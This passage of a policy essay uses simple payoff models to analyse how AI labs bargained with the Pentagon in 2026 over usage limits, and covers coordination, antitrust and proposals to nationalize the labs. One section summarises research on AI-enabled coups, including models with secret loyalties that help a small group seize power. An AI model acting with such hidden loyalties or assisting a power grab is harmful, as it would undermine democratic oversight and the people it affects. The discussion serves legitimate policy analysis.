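That outcome resembles what happened on 27 February 2026, when Anthropic held to its two limits and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) says Anthropic "resisted more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government". The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI says its contract protects similar limits. If it does, OpenAI gave up less than lab B does in the example.

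### When a rival's choice matters

Between these two cases, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose both labs value their limits at 8. A lab that refuses alone gets −2, which is worse than accepting. If both refuse, each gets 6, which is better than the 4 it would get by accepting while the other refused. Each lab would therefore refuse if it were sure the other would too, and otherwise accept. With these payoffs, the same holds for any value between 6 and 10.

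More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI described their companies' position in similar terms in a February open letter, reported in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and said the strategy worked only if none of them knew where the others stood. That is correct if each lab values its limits at 8. If each values them at 3, a lab that knows its rival will refuse still gains 4 by accepting.

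Altman offered some of the missing assurance. He told his staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The memo did not bind OpenAI, though, and the company was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged the labs to refuse together. It acknowledged that replacing Anthropic looked commercially rational, but argued that the labs would have power if they acted together because frontier models were scarce. It also warned that abandoning their limits under pressure would destroy the credibility of all their other safety promises. In the model, a lab that took this warning seriously would put a higher value on its limits.

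By then the labs could no longer all refuse together, because xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. If the other three had refused, the military could still have bought Grok. Adding suppliers makes a joint refusal harder, since a single lab that accepts can defeat it. A formal pact might also have broken antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. An agreement about surveillance would differ from one about fees, but company lawyers would probably still advise against the legal risk.

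### How punishment changes the result

In the example, a lab that refuses alone loses 10 through lost business and official punishment. Suppose lost business accounts for 4 and punishment for 6. Without the punishment, a lab that valued its limits at 3 would get −1 by refusing alone, so it would still accept. But a lab that valued them at 5 would get 1, so it would refuse even if its rival had signed. With the punishment, that lab would get −5 by refusing, so it would accept too.

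Competition alone can therefore produce matching terms among labs that care only a little about their limits. The government needs threats to get labs that care more to accept those terms. Frightened customers inflict part of the punishment, so the government does not have to inflict all of it. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer said in March that worried customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts.

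Competition explains the differences between the labs' contracts better than common direction does. Google gave up more control over its safety filters than OpenAI says it did, as would be expected if each company bargained separately. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also been openly hostile to each other. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump", and Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. A private agreement between these two on how to treat the Pentagon therefore seems unlikely, although their hostility doesn't rule out common direction.

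The labs face the same problem when no contract is involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Each lab might prefer a slower race, but a lab that slowed by itself would risk losing to the others.

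The model leaves out that labs negotiate with the government repeatedly. A lab that undercuts a rival this year may need that rival's support next year, which gives it some reason to hold back. Employees can also make a lab value its limits more by threatening to leave. Fortune reported that an open letter asking Google and OpenAI to refuse had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, but Google signed its classified-network agreement in April.

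### Several labs and one executive

Concerns about a seizure of power make the labs' independence from one another more important. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country. Anyone who attempts this today needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection. The paper's main concerns are AI loyal to a few leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and powerful abilities that only a small group can access.

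Hadshar and Davidson had already considered how the number of developers affects this risk, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They give several reasons why separate projects are safer than one:

- Rival developers have the expertise to discover misconduct or a secretly disloyal model, and an incentive to expose it.
- Competition pushes companies to sell their best models widely, so no group keeps a large advantage over everyone else.
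- The government has limited attention ("there's only one President"), so it will probably become less closely integrated with each of several projects than with a single one.

They conclude that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. For example, a single project might be easier to protect from spies, but it would also be a more tempting target.

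This protection works best against the head of a lab. If one executive tried to use a company's models to take power, the government and the other labs would have comparable models to resist with. It works less well against a president whom all the labs supply, because the president may need only one willing lab to help with an abuse.

Suppose there are four labs, and each has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the president would have a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier, compared with 20% if there were only one such lab. A single lab tied closely to the government would probably be less willing to refuse, as Hadshar and Davidson's argument implies. But its chance of refusing would have to fall below 41% for four labs to offer better protection.

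However, having more labs makes exposure more likely. If each lab has a 30% chance of discovering and revealing the abuse, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 76%. These figures are also invented and assume the labs act independently. If one threat could silence all four, the extra labs would add very little to the chance of exposure.

Classified work makes exposure less likely, because a lab cannot inspect a rival's model on a secret network and may not know how the military uses its own. Standard contract terms also weaken the argument about limited attention, because a president need not supervise four companies closely if one policy sets the terms for all of them, as the "any lawful use" policy was meant to do. Wide access to models offers more lasting protection, but officials could also weaken it by deciding who gets a new model first.

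Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs prohibit help with coups in their models' instructions and in their terms of service for government customers. A coup is illegal, so the "any lawful use" term already excludes it in principle, but the executive branch would be interpreting the law during a crisis over its own conduct. A model that refused to help, or a contract with a fixed prohibition, would not depend on that interpretation. Such rules could do more to prevent an abuse by the president than adding a fifth or sixth supplier with no limits of its own.

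### Arguments over government control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership and softer arrangements such as shareholdings. He argues that nobody knows in advance which designs or businesses will succeed, and that people learn this through competition among many companies. Government owners would instead have to decide which firms deserved support and which uses of AI were worthwhile. Thierer also fears for free speech, since AI models are a communications technology. He would address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

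Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean shareholdings and profit-sharing, whereas Cheng and Katzke also include pressure that leaves ownership unchanged. Thierer's objection to officials choosing winners still applies to the government's approval of customers in June, which involved no shares. General rules would not settle the Pentagon disputes, however, because any government that buys AI has to agree terms with a supplier.

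The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should take over the AI companies without paying for them. He says a few untrustworthy owners control a dangerous technology that could destroy office jobs and is becoming part of the security state. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also criticises Anthropic's draft bill, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He sees public ownership as a matter of sovereignty and thinks the Defense Production Act could help achieve it.

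A government takeover would face serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Even if a takeover were legal, it would put every model under the executive branch, which runs the security agencies that Ackerman distrusts. He could answer that those agencies already use the models and that the public currently has no ownership or vote.

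Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make a more limited case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose public ownership if the labs fail financially. They argue that commercial pressure has pulled both labs away from their founding ideals, and that public models could serve democratic values instead of profits. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose stock-market listing went ahead three months after the article appeared.

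Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center are more concerned with whether anyone checks the companies' products than with who owns the companies. They want the military to test AI properly before relying on it, and note that Congress often cannot learn which systems the Pentagon has or how well they work. Human supervision may not be enough, because operators can become too willing to accept a machine's recommendation. Toh and Ayoub point to Gaza, where inaccurate AI-generated intelligence contributed to Israeli strikes that killed civilians.

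Others want Congress to set the limits. In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro warned that threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act would turn a contract negotiation into something more coercive. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls the present system flexible but "profoundly inadequate". If competition explains the labs' behaviour, legislation that set the same limit for every supplier would give the labs the benefits of a joint refusal without requiring them to trust one another.

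### The argument from competition with China

People who want the labs to work more closely with the government usually cite China. Hegseth wants the military to adopt AI faster than its adversaries, Axios reported, and has insisted on unrestricted access to the labs' models as part of that effort. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whom Toh and Ayoub quote, says the West has "empirically lost deterrence" towards China because of red tape and overregulation. On this view, delay is itself dangerous, because careful procurement doesn't help much if an opponent already has better weapons.

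The argument is a good reason for faster testing, more computing power and better security at the labs, but a weaker one for the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic had accepted military work in general, including offensive cyber operations, and its ban on mass surveillance of Americans had little to do with fighting China. Its ban on fully autonomous weapons could matter more if China used such weapons and they worked well.

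Close cooperation between the labs and the government could also provoke the competition with China it is supposed to win. The Cairo Review essay argues that if American labs keep moving closer to the government, Beijing will treat them as part of a national-security project and pull its own labs closer. Its author sees no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in China's military industry, though much of that work would be secret. Hadshar and Davidson similarly warn that merging the American projects might lead China to speed up its own.

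American control could also drive away foreign customers. A hospital or bank abroad that lost Fable 5 overnight in June has reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download and run itself. Some governments may do the same for their own agencies. The labs would then have less private revenue to rely on if they refused a demand from Washington.
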